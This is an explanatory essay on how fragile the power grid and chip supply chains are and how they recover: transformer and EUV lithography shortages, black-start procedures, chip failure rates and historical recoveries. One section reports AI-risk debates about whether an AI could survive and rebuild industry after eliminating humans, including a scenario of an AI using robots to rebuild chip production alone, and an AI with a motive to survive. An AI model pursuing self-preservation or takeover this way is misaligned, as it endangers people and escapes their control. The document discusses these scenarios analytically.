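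The transformer shortage could get worse. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins study that found the United States could be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, or about 25% short if a trade disruption cuts off materials. Data centres could account for up to two thirds of the shortfall in grid equipment.

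Transformer factories can't expand quickly either. A Hitachi Energy executive said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that the machines used to make large transformers can take two to four years to obtain. Manufacturers also have to train engineers and secure a special steel for the transformers' cores, which only one mill in the United States produces. If that mill lost power because its own transformer had failed, American factories would need foreign steel to build a replacement. A country can survive a shortage by importing what it lacks, but the shortage would be much more dangerous if the same fault had also stopped factories abroad.

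The equivalent for advanced chips is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints their finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker, and it shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML (2026) planned capacity for about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027. If an accident destroyed 20 machines, replacing them would take almost a quarter of the output planned for 2027. ASML has already warned that it will not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026).

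These waits overstate how long an urgent repair would take, because customers spend much of the time in a queue. An EUV machine arrives more than a year after a customer orders it, but ASML took about 22 weeks to build one and is trying to cut that to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML could therefore replace a few destroyed machines within months if other customers agreed to wait. Equipment on order for new fabs and data centres is in effect a reserve for repairs. Transformers are harder to divert, because manufacturers usually build them to one customer's design.

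Losing ASML's factory would be worse than losing any of its customers' fabs. No other company could build its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and fabs rely on ASML's engineers to keep the existing machines running. But the chips in grid controls and cars are mostly older designs that don't need EUV, so even this loss would not stop grid repairs.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

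Most power stations need electricity before they can generate any, because they have to run pumps, fans, cooling systems and controls. After a total blackout, operators therefore begin with a few stations that can start by themselves, in a procedure called a black start. Gracia, O’Connor and colleagues (2019), in *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources*, describe the steps:

1. A small source at the station, such as a diesel generator, powers the controls and starts the main turbine.
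2. The station energises a route through the transmission lines, called a cranking path, to another power station.
3. That station starts and helps to power others, forming an electrical island with a limited number of customers.
4. Operators match the islands' frequencies and join them together.

Grid operators have to reconnect customers slowly after a blackout. An electric motor draws about ten times its normal power as it starts, so a district that has been dark for hours can briefly need far more electricity than it did before. If an isolated section of the grid has 100 megawatts to spare and operators reconnect motors that normally use 15, the motors could briefly draw 150 and black out the section again.

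Hydroelectric stations are the best at starting without power from the grid, known as a black start, because the reservoir stores their energy and they need little electricity to get going. They make up about 10% of American generating capacity but about 40% of the units that utilities maintain for black starts. Gas turbines start quickly, but they need gas under pressure, and keeping a pipeline pressurised takes electricity. Nuclear stations usually take several days to restart.

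The gas problem is a repair loop that planners found in advance. According to the *Black Start Procedure* (2025) of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, a group of grid and pipeline operators plans how to send power first to the gas facilities that supply black start units. ERCOT tests those units, sometimes without notice. It says restoring the whole region could take "multiple days to weeks". Hackaday's *Black Starts* gives a longer estimate of weeks or months for the collapse that Texas narrowly avoided in February 2021.

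Spain and Portugal took less than a day to restore power after their 2025 blackout, partly because lines from neighbouring countries supplied the power to begin the restart. By 31 December 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days, according to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*. Plans like these assume that the equipment is mostly intact. They could also fail if they came to rely on an AI system in a data centre that had lost power or its connection to the grid's control rooms, so operators need a plan that works without the AI.

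### Power fails at once, chips fail slowly

A power cut stops most of a fab immediately, but a halt in chip production doesn't immediately stop power stations, because installed chips keep working. The first to run short are manufacturers of new cars, servers and grid equipment, whose stocks last weeks or months. Existing equipment is at risk only when a chip fails and there is no spare.

Good data on how quickly installed chips wear out are scarce. The best figures are for GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI computing system, and projected that bigger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cope with failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites one failure every 56.6 hours in a cluster of 3,000 GPUs, or about 5 a year for every 100 GPUs. A restart or minor repair can clear many such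 failures, so the share of chips lost for good should be lower.

Even a pessimistic failure rate would leave time to act. If 5% of the chips in a data centre died each year and nobody could replace them, 77% would still work after five years. At 15% a year, 44% would. Operators could stretch the supply by running chips more gently, taking parts from broken machines and dropping less important work.

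A lasting deadlock between fabs and grids is hard to produce. A grid failure would stop the fabs at once, but the grid could run for years after the fabs stopped before it was seriously weakened. If the transformers survived, operators would probably restore power long before then. The main danger is a long loss of power, which requires widespread physical damage. Most AI errors are unlikely to cause that, because protective devices disconnect overloaded equipment before it burns out. An error that disabled or badly miscalibrated those devices at many substations would be an exception.

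This timetable is least reliable for AI services. If a grid operator depends on one to balance supply and demand, losing it affects the grid within minutes, even if the chips it runs on would have lasted for years.

### Does modern industry collapse without its logistics?

Writers on AI risk have also debated how fragile industry is, because they want to know whether an AI could survive after destroying the people who keep industry running. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that it probably couldn't. Power stations need people to replace broken parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who learned it on the job. An AI would have to practise all this work before it could be confident of surviving alone,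 and people might notice it practising.

A reader objected that the article missed obvious partial solutions because it didn't try to solve these problems from the AI's point of view. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed several. He imagines that everyone has died, leaving one human-level AI on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes thinks this growing population of AIs would have decades to rebuild chip production, because solar panels can last 30 years and well-kept GPUs might last as long.

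He also argues that today's supply chain is complicated because companies have optimised it for cost. A simpler one could use electron beams to draw circuit patterns, with machines that are far easier to build than EUV machines but very slow. If an EUV machine prints 200 wafers an hour and an electron-beam machine needs 20 hours for one, it would take 4,000 electron-beam machines to match one EUV machine. A society with no alternative could do this, even though it would be absurd for a business.

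A commenter who disagreed with Byrnes expected power generation to break down within weeks or months, and thought that AIs that hadn't first automated the economy might be unable to keep producing robots for 300 to 3,000 years. The commenter gave little evidence for these numbers. After Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his scenario didn't use the grid, the commenter agreed that it could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly".

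Each side is partly right. A grid without operators would probably fail quickly, because someone or something has to balance it and supply it with fuel. But electron beams replace only one kind of step in chipmaking. A fab would still need pure silicon, gases and chemicals, and machines for hundreds of other steps, and Byrnes doesn't show how long rebuilding the industries that supply them would take.

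Industrial accidents are also much less severe than the case they were debating. Even a very bad one would leave millions of engineers alive, with their manuals and most of their machines. If a few robots could eventually rebuild industry, these engineers surely could too, provided they had food, water and enough time.

AI's dependence on industry also protects us less from accidents than from deliberate harm. An AI that plans ahead and wants to survive has a reason to keep the grid running, but a biased etching controller doesn't plan, so depending on industry doesn't make its mistakes any less likely.

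Even the protection from deliberate harm may be temporary. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could run its own mines, factories, fabs and power plants without human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within 5–10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's summary, *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*. Robots that could do this work could also make industry easier to repair after an accident, as long as they didn't depend on whatever had failed.

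### What real recoveries show

Past recoveries support the view that industry could repair itself. In Hiroshima, power returned to the surviving districts the day after the atomic bomb, and some trams were running within three days. West German industry had lost many factories and much of its transport by 1945, yet its output passed the 1936 level by about 1950. When the 2011 earthquake stopped Renesas's Naka plant, customers sent up to 2,500 people a day to help repair it.

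Other recoveries have been slower. Puerto Rico took about 11 months to restore power to everyone after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Its grid was already in poor condition, and crews and equipment had to arrive by sea or air. From October 2022, Russian strikes destroyed transformers across Ukraine faster than factories could replace them. Repair crews, spare parts and donated equipment from abroad helped the grid survive that winter, though with long rolling blackouts.

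An industry can lose skills without a disaster. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, in 1989. When it needed more about a decade later, it had few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had left. Engineers took years to make it again, and their first attempts failed partly because the original material's properties had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important. This supports AI Impacts' point about unwritten knowledge, although the engineers did eventually succeed.

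All these places had help from others whose industry still worked. West Germany, for example, received American aid and could import machines. If the AI used in every major industrial country had the same fault, there might be nowhere left to provide such help, and there is no historical case of recovery under those conditions to learn from.

The closest evidence on this question comes from studies of nuclear war, though they deal with far greater destruction. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected hardship but concluded that the historical record didn't justify pessimism about eventual recovery. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, was more cautious and thought that beyond certain levels of attack, a viable economy would be unlikely without preparation. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the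 aftermath as "a race, with economic viability as the prize". Industries would use up their inventories and then close until their supplies resumed.

A delay of a few months could determine whether industry runs out of spare parts before production recovers. Suppose industry needs 100 spare parts a month to keep running, has 600 in stock, and can make only 40 a month after a disaster. If production rises by 5 a month from the start, the total shortfall is 390 parts, which the stock covers. If production stays at 40 for an extra four months before it starts to rise, the shortfall is 630 and the stock runs out. The machines that make the parts may then break down, because they need spare parts too.

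### Spare parts and priorities

When replacements take longer to arrive, utilities need more spares. Suppose a utility has 100 large transformers, one of which fails in an average year, and orders a replacement after each failure. When delivery took six months, two spares would have been enough about 98.6% of the time. With a delivery time of two and a half years, the utility needs six spares for the same protection. Even six might not be enough if one faulty setting damaged several transformers at once.

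The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend standard transformer designs, cheap sensors to monitor load, and recycling of materials from retired units. Standard designs would let many utilities share a pool of spares, since few are likely to need one in the same month unless their transformers share a fault.

Manual operation can keep the surviving machines working while people wait for parts, though it doesn't replace the broken ones. For example, a grid operator with trained staff and radios could restart part of the network by hand. In Danziger and Barabási's model, a small amount of independent repair capacity like this prevents a deadlock.

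Yury Dvorkin, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, expects scarce transformers to go to the highest bidder, which may be a data centre company rather than a small utility, Tuddenham reports. That may be efficient in normal times, but after a disaster it could delay repairs, because the small utility might power the mill that makes the steel for new transformers.
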